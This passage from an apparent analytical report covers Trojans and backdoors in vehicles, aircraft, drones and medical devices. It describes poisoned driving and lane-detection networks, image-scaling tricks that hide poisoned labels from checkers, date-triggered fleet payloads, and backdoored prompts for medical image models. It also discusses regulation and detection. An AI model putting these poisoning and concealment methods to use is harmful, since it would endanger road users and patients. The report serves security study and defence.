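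The researchers also tried smoothing the recorded movements before training, hoping to blur the trigger. This reduced the failure rate from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the payload was sudden braking, but every drive still failed when the payload was the left turn.

MetaDrive gave the agent processed information about its surroundings, so the agent didn't have to interpret camera images or raw lidar data. On a real road, errors in tracking the other cars might prevent the trigger from working, although cars are much easier to detect from a distance than a sticker. The attacker would also need two drivers who can time their movements precisely, and those drivers would be close to any crash they caused.

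### Traffic cones and lane detection

The oldest of these experiments was also the closest to real road conditions. Han, Yang and colleagues attacked networks that find lane markings in camera images (*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, 2022). The trigger was two ordinary traffic cones in an arrangement they couldn't find in common traffic data sets.

They poisoned between 20 and 100 of 3,626 training images by adding the cones and redrawing the lane in the wrong direction. They then measured the error as the angle between the correct and predicted directions of travel. With 20 poisoned images, the average error was between 16 and 25 degrees when the cones were present, depending on the network. When the cones were absent, it stayed below 3 degrees, as it did in networks without a Trojan.

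A second version was meant to get past people checking the labels. Training programs usually shrink images first, and an attacker can alter a large image so that it looks different once shrunk. A checker sees a road bending right, with correctly labelled lanes and no cones. The network receives an image of a road bending left, with cones, but with the lane labels for a right-hand bend. This version produced average errors of 21 to 35 degrees.

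Han and colleagues then tested the attacks on a development vehicle for Baidu's Apollo driving software and a smaller unmanned ground vehicle, in a car park and an ordinary road area. The smaller vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, turned left and hit the trees beside the road. The Trojan caused this crash using objects that anyone could buy. But the researchers present the road tests as examples, without counting successes and failures, so the tests don't show how often the attack would work.

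### What can stop a wrong perception from becoming a crash

A car may have other sensors, a stored map, automatic emergency braking and a driver. Each protects against some payloads better than others.

| Payload | Other sensors or a map | Automatic emergency braking | Attentive driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rider disappears from the camera's report | Radar or lidar may still detect the rider | Can brake, if it doesn't rely on the same network | Can brake, if there is time |
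| The car misreads a stop sign | A map may show the stop, but radar can't read the sign | Doesn't react to signs | Can see the sign and brake |
| The lane seems to bend the wrong way | A map may show the bend, and lidar may detect a kerb | Reacts only to an obstacle ahead | Has very little time |
| The car brakes for an object that isn't there | Radar or lidar may show an empty road | Doesn't prevent needless braking | Can override it, but the car behind must react too |

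Extra sensors help only if the Trojan cannot control how the car uses them. If separate programs process the camera and radar data, a disagreement between them can make the car slow down. If a single network receives both, an attacker can train it to ignore the radar when the trigger appears. Emergency braking also offers little protection if it gets its list of objects from the network with the Trojan. A monitor that checks the car's behaviour independently avoids this problem.

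Tracking objects over time removes brief errors. Suppose a car accepts a sign only if the network reports it in at least eight of ten consecutive frames. If a trigger fools the network in half of the frames, and the frames are independent, the car accepts the wrong sign only about 5% of the time. If it fools the network in 90% of frames, the car accepts the wrong sign about 93% of the time. A moderate fall in the success rate per frame can therefore make an attack much less dangerous. Real frames aren't independent, though, because consecutive images show nearly the same view in the same light. Tracking may even help some Trojans. In *BadDreamer*, the attack worked 86.2% of the time when the rider was in all four frames, but 64.8% when the test also included clips with the rider in only some of them.

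How much a driver can help depends on how quickly the payload takes effect. At 50 km/h, a car heading 20 degrees away from its lane moves sideways at about 4.8 metres per second. A 1.8-metre-wide car in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it crosses the line in about 0.2 seconds. Turning to that angle takes some extra time, but a driver who is only supervising may still react too late. A missed stop sign leaves more time if the driver is watching the road, but a driverless taxi has no driver to intervene.

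### Why a fleet is different

Cars of the same model usually run the same software, and an over-the-air update can install a Trojan in all of them. With a date as the trigger, the payload can then occur in every car that is on the road at the time. A rough estimate of the number of crashes is

expected crashes = N × r × s × c,

where N is the number of cars with the Trojan, r is the share of them that encounters the trigger, s is the share of those using the affected function, and c is the chance that the payload causes a crash.

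The table assumes 500,000 affected cars, with 10% on the road at rush hour, one in five of those drivers using the affected function, and the payload causing a crash 1% of the time. For the sticker, it assumes that 2,000 vehicles pass the sign in a day and that 2% of them have the Trojan. All of these numbers are illustrative.

| Trigger | Cars that encounter it | Cars using the function | Expected crashes |
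|---|---|---|---|
| A date and time at rush hour | 50,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| A sticker on one sign for one day | 40 | 8 | 0.08 |
| Two cars passing one chosen victim | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The same Trojan could therefore cause about 100 crashes in one evening or almost none, depending on its trigger. The least certain number is c, which none of the driving experiments measured. If c were 0.01% instead of 1%, the date trigger would cause about one crash.

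Failures from a random fault, such as a loose connector, are usually spread over months, so the manufacturer can recall the remaining cars after the first few. A date trigger gives no such warning, because the affected cars fail at the same time. Releasing an update to 1% of cars first would reveal a payload that acts immediately, but not one set for the following year. Digital signatures don't solve the problem either, because they only show that an update came from someone with the manufacturer's key. The manufacturer may have signed malicious code unknowingly, or knowingly, as Volkswagen did when it improved its defeat device through an update.

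For buses, a payload can do serious damage without causing a crash. An operator can usually replace a few broken-down buses with spares, but it won't have enough if most of its fleet stops on the same morning.

### Ruter's test of electric buses

In 2025, Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, tested two electric buses to find out what their manufacturers could do remotely. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter wanted to know whether the buses could send out camera images and whether anyone could interfere with them from outside. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes how it put them inside a mountain, isolated from outside signals.

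The cameras weren't connected to the internet, so Ruter saw no risk that they would transmit pictures. Unlike the VDL bus, the Yutong bus could receive over-the-air updates, which gave the manufacturer direct digital access to each bus for updates and diagnostics. A mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card also reached the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. Ruter didn't report stopping the bus this way, finding a Trojan, or seeing any misuse of the connection.

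Manufacturers openly offer remote updates and diagnostics, so the connection also isn't a remote-access backdoor in the sense used earlier. But an update channel could carry a Trojan into every bus, and outsiders might also get into it. Ruter says experts found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and other companies use. The platform's provider has since addressed them.

Yutong rejected Ruter's conclusion. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company told the *Berliner Zeitung* that remote control was "technically impossible". It said the bus's communication unit has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes, and that updates require the operator's approval and affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions. It also said it stores data from buses in the EU on Amazon servers in Frankfurt.

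The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest, since Ruter doesn't claim that anyone can steer the bus from China. Ruter is concerned about the battery and power supply, because a bus without power can't run even if nobody can send commands to its motor. The accounts conflict on whether the manufacturer can reach a system that the bus needs to drive. Ruter had a bus to examine, while Yutong knows the design but has a commercial interest in the answer. An independent test could settle the question by trying to disable a bus through the update channel on a closed site.

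Comparing the two buses reveals little about their countries of origin, because one bus was new and the other was three years old. Sustainable Bus argues that the risk comes from over-the-air updates, which other manufacturers also offer, and cites the new Mercedes eIntouro as an example. A new European bus with the same features might have produced similar findings.

Ruter found the connection fairly easy to control, because the bus's systems are only loosely linked and its critical functions have a single route to the outside. It is introducing ways to cut that route, and to delay incoming signals so that it can inspect updates before they reach the bus. It is also developing firewalls, setting stricter security requirements for future purchases and working with the authorities on national rules. The delay gives the operator a chance to notice an unexpected update, but if an update contains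 a neural network, inspectors may not recognise a Trojan in its weights. A long delay would also hold back security fixes.

Ruter compares the functions of today's buses to those of a car from 2016. It expects the risk to grow as buses gain driver assistance, autonomy and more closely connected systems, and it wants to act before the next generation arrives. Its findings prompted reviews abroad. In November 2025, the Danish transport company Movia was examining the risk in its own Chinese buses, and Britain's Department for Transport was working with the National Cyber Security Centre to look into Yutong buses.

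### Rules on how manufacturers manage security

Two United Nations regulations cover cars, buses and lorries in many countries. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to have a system for managing cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers. Manufacturers must assess the risks to each vehicle type, test its protections and monitor for attacks after sale. The threats listed in the regulation include abuse of access by a manufacturer's own staff and tampering with updates. UN Regulation 156 requires a similar system for managing software updates. Manufacturers must protect updates against tampering, record which software each vehicle type has, and ensure that a failed update leaves the vehicle in a safe state. In the EU, both regulations have applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

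These regulations make it harder for an outsider to send a false update, and they require manufacturers to ask their suppliers about security. They help less when the malicious code comes from the manufacturer or a trusted supplier, because the update then arrives through the approved process with a valid signature. They also don't set a specific test for Trojans in neural networks. Norway applies the same vehicle approval rules as the EU, so a new Yutong bus there would normally have to comply with both regulations. But Yutong could still have the access that worried Ruter, because the regulations allow remote updates.

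### Rules on where suppliers come from

The United States doesn't apply the UN regulations. Instead, the Bureau of Industry and Security's connected-vehicle rule restricts who may supply the technology. From model year 2027, it bans Chinese- or Russian-linked software for a car's external communications and for automated driving systems that can perform the whole driving task. The ban extends to communications hardware, such as modems, from model year 2030. Manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell new cars with these technologies in the United States from model year 2027, even if they build the cars there.

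A company can apply for a specific authorisation to do something the rule would otherwise forbid. This matters to manufacturers with ties to China. Ford, for example, has imported the Lincoln Nautilus from a Chinese joint venture. Polestar, a Swedish brand under Chinese ownership, told the Commerce Department in 2024 that the draft rule would effectively bar it from selling cars in the United States, even those built in South Carolina. The rule applies only to vehicles weighing less than 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it wouldn't cover a full-sized bus like the one Ruter tested. In 2025 the bureau said it planned separate rules for lorries and buses.

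The best argument for the American approach is that it doesn't depend on finding the Trojan, which ordinary tests would probably miss. The bureau also argues that Chinese law can compel companies to help the state, whatever their managers intend. Excluding such suppliers leaves a hostile government with fewer companies it could use to reach an entire fleet. This could be worthwhile even if an attack is unlikely in any one year, because a single date trigger could affect thousands of cars at once.

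But a permitted supplier can also deliver a Trojan. The software in the Volkswagen case came from German companies. The XZ Utils attacker used an invented identity, and the Ultralytics attacker hijacked a legitimate project to publish malicious releases. An American company could also unknowingly train its driving network on poisoned public data, and the network would still comply with the rule.

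Some of the gaps are in the rule itself. Its software ban excludes firmware (the built-in software that directly controls a piece of hardware) and most open-source software. It also exempts software supplied before 17 March 2026, as long as companies with the prohibited links don't change or maintain it afterwards. A Trojan already in that software could remain, although its author could no longer update it legally. The hardware ban covers communications equipment but not the chips that run a driving network, where the chip Trojans described earlier would be.

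The rule therefore protects more against a government that uses a supplier it controls than against Trojans in general. A carmaker that complies still has to check its data, models and tools, wherever they come from. The UN regulations make the carmaker responsible for those checks but leave it to work out how to find a Trojan.

China has a mandatory standard for vehicle cybersecurity, GB 44495-2024, which has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026. Like UN Regulation 155, it requires manufacturers to manage security, but it also sets technical requirements and tests for the vehicle itself. It bars cars from sending data directly abroad, with exceptions such as a user visiting a foreign website. A companion standard, GB 44496-2024, covers software updates.

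## Aircraft and drones

Most of the software that flies an airliner contains nothing learned from data. In simplified form, an autopilot that holds a chosen height calculates

pitch command = k₁ × (selected height − actual height) − k₂ × rate of climb.

Engineers choose the constants k₁ and k₂ and can explain what each term does. Automatic landing systems use similar calculations and normally follow radio beams from the runway. A Trojan in such a system would have to be malicious code or an altered chip. A neural network that finds a landing site in a camera image can also pick up a Trojan from its training data.

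### Where aircraft use machine learning

Certified airliners have few learned components, if any. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), told Asia-Pacific regulators in September that AI was moving from research into practical use. It said people were already exploring uses such as assistance to pilots and air traffic controllers, drone operations and predictive maintenance, but it didn't name any approved system on board an aircraft. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer had expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025 (*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*). According to Dubois, the first candidates were systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun, followed by traffic detection (*EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*).

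In the United States, Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, has developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has agreed on the evidence that Collins must supply to get it certified. A Trojan in this network could recommend a poor altitude, but the pilots would still have to accept the advice and get clearance from air traffic control.

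Learned components are much more common in drones. Many small drones use neural networks to follow a person or avoid obstacles. EASA also gives the example of a delivery drone that checks its landing pad for objects. Most small drones don't go through the certification that an airliner does, because regulators mainly limit where and how they may fly.

### A Trojan in a drone's landing system

In *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*, Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) planted a Trojan in a network that recognises landing pads. They flew a custom-built drone over various pads and took more than 5,000 images from its videos. They used 60% of the images for training, 20% for checks during training and 20% for the final test.

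The abstract names DroNet, a network designed to steer drones, but the researchers describe training VGG16, a general image-recognition network. They started with a version already trained on ordinary photographs and added new final layers. They then put the trigger, a small chessboard pattern, into 30% of the training data and gave those images wrong labels. The finished network was 96.4% accurate on clean images and 73.3% accurate on images with the trigger.

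A share of 30% is far higher than in the experiments described earlier. Someone who runs the training could poison that much, but not someone who slips a few pictures into a public collection.

The fall in accuracy also doesn't reveal how reliably the Trojan works. Let s be the share of triggered test images whose correct answer differs from the attacker's target, and a the attack success rate on those images. If we ignore ordinary mistakes, the share of wrong answers is

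s × a = 26.7%.

If the correct answer differed from the target in every image, the Trojan worked 27% of the time. If it differed in half of them, the Trojan worked 53% of the time, and if it differed in 26.7%, the Trojan worked every time. Ahmari and colleagues don't report s or a. They also don't report how a network without the Trojan performs on the same triggered images, so the pattern may have caused some of the errors by covering part of the pad.

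The accuracy on clean images may also be overstated. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so if the researchers split the frames at random, many test images would have had a close copy in the training set.

This test covered image classification. The drone collected the pictures, but the network didn't control it in any reported flight. During a real descent, a drone's camera captures the pad many times from changing heights. If the camera has a 60-degree field of view and the software shrinks each image to 224 pixels across, the size this network accepts, a 30-centimetre sticker would be about two pixels wide from 30 metres up and 12 pixels wide from 5 metres. The drone might therefore identify the pad correctly at first and misclassify it only in the last few metres.

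The consequences depend on the rest of the system. A drone that fails to recognise a real landing pad can hover, try again or fly elsewhere, so the failure is dangerous mainly when the battery is low. Mistaking a road for a pad would be worse, although a height sensor or a stored position might stop the landing. Measuring the danger would require flying the drone, at least in a simulator, and counting failed landings with and without the trigger.

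Ahmari and colleagues say they also developed a framework for identifying networks with Trojans. It compares a network's accuracy with and without the trigger, so it helps only a tester who already has the trigger.

### The ProASIC3 dispute

The best-known claim of a hidden function in a military or aerospace chip concerns the ProASIC3, an FPGA (a reconfigurable chip). In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) reported what they called the first real-world detection of a backdoor in a military-grade FPGA. They said the backdoor was in the silicon itself, not in software loaded onto the chip, and that they had extracted the secret key that activates it. Scientific American's *A Hacker-Ready Chip* explains that someone with this access could reprogram supposedly secure memory and learn about the chip's internal logic.

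A draft of the paper became public by accident in May 2012. Skorobogatov's *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* describes the resulting rumours that Chinese manufacturers were putting backdoors into chips. ZDNet's *China not behind US military chip backdoor* reports that he rejected that explanation and attributed the function to the chip's manufacturer. Actel, a Californian company that later became part of Microsemi, had designed the chip in 2002.

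Microsemi denied that there was a deliberate backdoor. eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries* quotes its explanation that the researchers were describing an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis. The company said this facility was disabled in all shipped chips, and that once a customer had programmed a chip, nobody could enter the facility without that customer's passcode.

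The researchers replied that the protection was incomplete. They said Microsemi didn't tell customers that they had to program a special fuse to protect the function with both the passcode and the backdoor key. They also claimed that their technique could recover a passcode within hours, according to Computerwoche's *Microsemi denies existence of backdoor in its chips, researchers disagree*. Microsemi said it couldn't confirm this because it lacked their equipment. SecurityWeek also asked what kind of device the researchers had tested, since Microsemi said it checked that the facility was disabled on shipped chips.

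Both sides accept that the chip contains a privileged function, but they disagree about why it is there and how well it is locked. Chip makers need test functions, and the security researcher Robert Graham argued at the time that this was probably an ordinary debugging feature. That seems more likely than sabotage, because it explains the evidence without assuming a malicious designer. But the evidence can't prove intent, and a customer whose chip can be unlocked has much the same problem whether or not the designers meant harm.

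The function also doesn't meet this report's definition of a Trojan, because nobody has shown that it makes a chip misbehave by itself. It gives access to somebody who has the key and can reach the chip's programming connection. The case is useful as evidence about Trojans in aircraft mainly because a powerful undocumented function remained in a widely sold chip for years before outsiders described it.

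### The 737 MAX as a non-malicious illustration

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how much harm flight-control software can do when it receives false input. Nobody planted the fault, and the software did not use machine learning.

Boeing added the software, called MCAS, to make the aeroplane handle like earlier 737s. If a sensor indicated the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The original version relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor MCAS was using read about 21 degrees too high. The pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after one of its sensors also gave a false reading. The two accidents killed 346 people.

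MCAS followed its specification on both flights. A Trojan that falsified the sensor's reading could in principle have had the same effect, and a check of the MCAS code would have found no tampering. The attacker could also have chosen the moment, such as just after take-off, when the pilots have little height to recover.

Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors' readings and doesn't act if they differ too much. It also acts only once each time the sensors indicate a high nose angle, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. These limits work whether a false reading is accidental or malicious, unless the same Trojan is in both sensors and makes their false readings agree.

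Boeing had also underestimated the danger. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the company had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". In its rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. Such ratings determine how thoroughly a manufacturer has to check its software.

### How certification can expose hidden code

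The main standard for software on aircraft is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. It sets an assurance level according to the worst effect a failure could have. At higher levels, tests must exercise the code more thoroughly. The last column of the table below shows where EASA said in its 2024 concept paper that it would initially accept neural networks trained on labelled examples.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise | Learned components |
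|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition that affects a decision, on its own | Not accepted at first |
| B | Hazardous | Both outcomes of every decision | Not accepted at first |
| C | Major | Every statement | Accepted |
| D | Minor | No set amount of the code | Accepted |

At levels A to C, every part of the source code must trace back to a requirement, and the developers must base their tests on those requirements. Suppose somebody adds a few lines that disable a control surface after a certain date. No requirement calls for these lines, so a reviewer should question them. The tests are also unlikely to run them, so a tool that records which lines have run would show a gap that the developers would have to explain.

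This check finds a Trojan without producing its trigger, a large advantage over ordinary testing. At level A, developers must also check any instructions the compiler added that don't trace directly to the source code. That makes an attack like Thompson's harder, but only if somebody examines the compiled program with tools the attacker doesn't control.

An attacker who can write requirements may still get past the reviewers. In the Volkswagen case, documentation presented part of the defeat device as a function related to engine noise. A similar false requirement would give malicious code an apparent purpose, and tests based on it would run that code, so it wouldn't show up as untested. At level D, developers don't have to trace the source code to requirements or measure which parts of it the tests ran.

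### Why learned weights escape these checks

A neural network's program mostly multiplies and adds numbers. It performs nearly the same operations for every input, so a single test can achieve 100% code coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. A Trojan in the weights adds no unexecuted lines for a coverage tool to flag. Reviewers also can't find it by looking for weights that match no requirement, because even in a clean network no individual weight corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise a runway in fog".

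EASA's approach, "learning assurance", is planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the network performs well enough on new data. Developers must document how they collected, labelled and prepared the data, and how they produced each version of the model. They must also show that moving the network from the training computer to the aircraft doesn't degrade its behaviour. If they change the hardware or software that runs it, they must work out which checks to repeat.

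These records could help an investigator find poisoned data or a tampered conversion tool. But they depend on the honesty of the people who keep them, and a list of sources doesn't show that each image is clean. EASA notes that estimates of how well a network will perform on new data describe average errors, whereas an attacker needs only one rare input that the network handles badly.

EASA asks developers to identify risks from deliberate attacks, such as data poisoning, choose protections and verify that they work. For example, it suggests testing for poisoning with STRIP, a method for detecting inputs that contain a trigger, before the model enters service. It also concedes that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in every case, and that protections for learned systems may weaken faster than those for standard aviation technology. Systems that contain learned components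 should therefore fail safely under an unforeseen attack.

The limit to levels C and D is probably the most useful protection for now, because it restricts the harm even if every inspector misses the Trojan. Under EASA's rules, developers can't justify a lower level for a network by saying that it is only one part of a larger system. The FAA is also starting with low-risk uses and with networks that don't change after installation. However, these limits depend on the original estimate of the danger. If developers wrongly assume that pilots will catch every mistake, as Boeing did with MCAS, they could assign a network a level that is too low for the harm it could cause.

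### Security rules and unfinished standards

The standard DO-326A, or ED-202A in Europe, sets out a security process for aircraft certification. The manufacturer identifies how unauthorised electronic access could endanger the aircraft, adds protections and checks that they work. The threats include malware and forged data. EASA has had matching rules for large aeroplanes and helicopters since 2020, and applies the same guidance to machine learning.

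Like the UN rules for cars, this process seems better suited to keeping out intruders than to detecting sabotage by a trusted supplier. A manufacturer can list the supplier as a threat, but it still needs a way to tell whether the model's weights contain a Trojan.

Rules written specifically for learned components are still incomplete. On 10 November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act by publishing NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to the regulations for each part of aviation. In September 2026, EASA still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal.

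EASA is also extending its guidance to more powerful systems. In June 2026, it opened a consultation on a third issue of its concept paper (EASA, 2026), which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", including operations with no human present. The poisoned driving agent described earlier was trained with a form of reinforcement learning.

The industry is writing its own standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, which is meant to do for learned components what DO-178C does for ordinary software. The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two bodies responsible. They planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

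The first issue will cover networks up to level C that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed after training. Information security is outside its scope. A separate report on security concerns is also still a draft, with the same target date. A developer could therefore follow the first issue completely without addressing Trojans.

The 2025 presentation also says that the standard treats supporting hardware, such as graphics processors, memory and sensors, as "random hardware". That treatment is suitable for a memory chip that wears out, but not for a Trojan, because spare processors of the same type would contain it too.

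Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worries about the draft's emphasis on the development process and wants more evidence about the finished system. The two kinds of evidence complement each other in detecting Trojans. A careful training record can expose suspicious data, but the record may be false. Tests on the finished network don't rely on the developer's records, though they can miss the trigger.

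### What Part-IS asks about suppliers

Certification covers the aircraft and its equipment, while a set of EU rules called Part-IS covers the security of the organisations that design, build, maintain and operate them. According to EASA, the rules have applied to design and production companies and airports since 16 October 2025, and to airlines, maintenance companies, air traffic services and aviation authorities, among others, since 22 February 2026.

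Each organisation must normally have a system for managing information security risks that could affect aviation safety. The organisation has to identify what an attacker could damage, estimate how likely and how serious the consequences would be, and reduce any risk it can't accept. It must also detect and report incidents.

Part-IS deals with suppliers mostly through these risk assessments. An organisation has to identify its connections with others that share its risks, which EASA's *Development of acceptable means of compliance and guidance material* (2023) calls "functional chains". The draft guidance recommends that the organisations agree on criteria for assessing risks and tell one another about any risks that remain. For example, an aircraft manufacturer that buys a vision network should consider what would happen if someone broke into the developer's training computers.

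This could reveal a weakness in the supply chain before an attacker uses it. It also gives the manufacturer a reason to demand information that suppliers might otherwise withhold. But a labelling contractor or chip maker usually has no aviation approval of its own, so the rules reach it only through its customers' contracts and checks. A small avionics company may have little power over a chip maker that sells to every industry. Like the UN rules for cars, Part-IS doesn't prescribe a test for Trojans.

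### US restrictions on foreign-made drones

The United States has restricted drones by country of origin. A law passed in 2023 bars federal agencies from buying drones from certain foreign companies, including those based in China. On 22 December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. New models on the list can't get the radio approval they need for sale in the United States. Retailers can keep selling models that already had approval, and owners can keep flying them.

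The FCC acted on an assessment by US security agencies. The agencies warned that foreign drones could allow surveillance, data theft and destructive operations over American territory, and mentioned the 2026 World Cup and the 2028 Olympics as possible targets. They also argued that relying on foreign suppliers weakens the American drone industry. DJI, the Chinese company that leads the world market, replied that the concerns about its data security were not based on evidence and reflected protectionism.

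In January 2026, the FCC granted exemptions until the start of 2027 to drones and components that the Defense Department has cleared, and to products with enough American content to count as domestic under federal purchasing rules. The Commerce Department had been preparing a separate drone rule similar to its rule for connected cars, but withdrew it that month.

The security argument is strongest for drones that receive updates from a manufacturer controlled by a hostile government, because one update can reach a whole fleet, as with cars. The industrial argument helps explain why the restriction covers allied countries as well as China. A ban on all new foreign drones is hard to justify as protection against Trojans, particularly when older Chinese models can stay in use.

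Like the rule for connected cars, the restriction doesn't guarantee that a permitted product is free of trojans, so the buyer of an American drone would still need to know where its neural networks came from.

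## Medical devices

A pilot who distrusts a recommended altitude can ignore it. Whether someone can also ignore a medical device's output depends on how that output reaches the patient. A bedside monitor provides information, such as a heart rate, and a nurse decides what to do. Diagnostic software advises a doctor by marking a suspicious area on an X-ray, and the doctor accepts or rejects the finding. An automated insulin delivery system acts directly on the patient, measuring glucose and changing the dose without a person approving each change.

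| Device | How an error reaches the patient | Who could notice | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Staff respond to a false reading, or fail to respond to a real emergency | Anyone who compares the screen with the patient or takes a manual measurement | Minutes at the bedside, longer if staff watch from another room |
| Diagnostic software | A doctor relies on a wrong finding | A radiologist who reads the same image independently, or a doctor who sees the patient later | The same day, or years later for a missed tumour |
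| Automated insulin delivery | The pump gives the wrong dose | The wearer or a carer, through symptoms or a finger-prick test | Usually within hours, but the wearer may be asleep |

A Trojan in a diagnostic neural network could harm many patients before anybody suspected the network, because a missed tumour produces no immediate symptoms and doctors sometimes miss tumours too. A wrong insulin dose can injure someone the same night, but its symptoms lead people to look for a cause. Neural networks are also most common in diagnostic devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them for radiology.

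### The Contec patient monitor

The best-known dispute about a hidden function in a medical device concerns the CMS8000, a patient monitor that contains no AI. The Chinese company Contec makes the monitor, which displays heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen, temperature and breathing. On 30 January 2025, the FDA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned hospitals about it. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) explains that an outside researcher had reported a vulnerability and unusual network traffic. CISA found the same hidden function in all three versions of the firmware it examined.

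When the function runs, it switches on the monitor's network connection and contacts a file store at a fixed internet address. The address belonged to a university, not to Contec or a hospital. If the function finds a particular file in the store, it copies everything there over the monitor's own programs. It doesn't check who made the files or record which ones it has replaced. Whoever controls the address could take over the monitor and make it display false readings.

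CISA considered it very unlikely that this was just an update mechanism, because proper update systems check files and track versions. It also found that the monitor tries to send patient data to the same address whenever it starts. When CISA tested this on a simulated network with an invented patient, the monitor began transmitting at once, but CISA saw only attempts to connect to the real address.

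The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) warns that an attacker might exploit every vulnerable monitor on a network at once. The Contec monitor is also sold as the Epsimed MN-120. The FDA knew of no cybersecurity incidents, injuries or deaths related to the vulnerabilities.

On 2 February, three days after the warning, the security company Claroty published a report disputing the word "backdoor", according to SC Media's *Backdoor in Contec CMS8000 monitors may allow faulty patient readings*. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* describes how researchers bought a monitor, removed its memory chip and read the software. They found the function that CISA had described, but they also found the address in Contec's manuals, which tell hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring server.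 In a hospital that follows these instructions, the monitor should send its data to the hospital's own server and fetch its updates from there.

On this account, Contec's mistake was to choose a public internet address instead of one reserved for private networks, so a monitor in a hospital with a different set-up would try to connect to an address outside the hospital. Claroty could start the update function only by pressing a button while the monitor started up, and it found no file store at the public address. Claroty concluded that the function was most likely an insecure design rather than a planted backdoor.

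The manuals are good evidence against a secret scheme to collect patient data, because a company running one would have little reason to print the address. The button is weaker evidence, because the monitor tries to send patient data without anyone pressing anything. Claroty's *CVE-2025-1204* also places the button-activated function in a program called "update", whereas CISA's January analysis concerned one called "monitor". Carelessness still seems the more likely explanation, but neither side has proved what Contec intended.

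Hospitals face much the same risk whether or not Contec planted the function deliberately. At a conference in 2022, Claroty had already demonstrated an attack in which it impersonated the address, installed its own software on a monitor and faked a patient's vital signs. If Contec planted the function deliberately, it is a remote-access backdoor. Nobody has shown that it makes the monitor give false readings by itself, so it isn't a Trojan in the sense used here, but an attacker could use it to install one.

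Contec's early attempts at a fix didn't remove the function. In one version, the company deleted the command that switched on the network at start-up, but the hidden function switched the network on again when needed. In February 2025, CISA added the button-activated function to its advisory as a further vulnerability. In July, the FDA announced a patch that solves the security problem by removing networking from the monitor. Staff can see the readings from a patched monitor only at the bedside, although some hospitals had bought it for its networking. In March 2026, the FDA's notice still listed this patch as its latest update.

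### Trojans in models that read scans and records

A hospital that wants a network for a particular diagnosis can start from a medical foundation model, a network pre-trained on medical images and text. One way to adapt the model that takes little compute is to keep its weights fixed and learn a "prompt", a short series of numbers that the model processes together with the names of the possible diagnoses. An attacker can put a Trojan in the prompt.

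*BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) builds on BAPLe, an attack of this kind from 2024. It trains the prompt together with a noise pattern too faint for people to see, so that the model gives the attacker's diagnosis whenever an image contains the noise. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across several models and data sets, and the models stayed accurate on clean images. The attacker could offer to train prompts as a service, or publish them for others to download. A hospital that scanned only the foundation model would find nothing wrong with it.

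Khan and colleagues tested whether such a prompt still works after being moved to another model, using four models and six data sets of chest X-rays and tissue images. The Trojans often carried over, but success depended on the data set and on which model the prompt came from. Switching to a different foundation model therefore does not reliably remove the Trojan if the hospital keeps the old prompt.

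To use this Trojan, the attacker must add the noise to the image file after the scan, which requires access to the hospital's network or image archive. Someone with that access could also delete the scan or swap it for another patient's. The Trojan's advantage is that the image still looks normal to a radiologist, so a second reader can catch the wrong diagnosis but is unlikely to see the cause.

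Networks that explain their decisions can still contain Trojans. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes Trojans in PIP-Net, a network that explains each classification by highlighting familiar-looking parts of the image. The attacks were designed to manipulate both the classifications and the explanations. In tests on skin lesions and bone X-rays, the trigger changed the classification of about 85% of the images that contained it. Accuracy fell by up to five percentage points.

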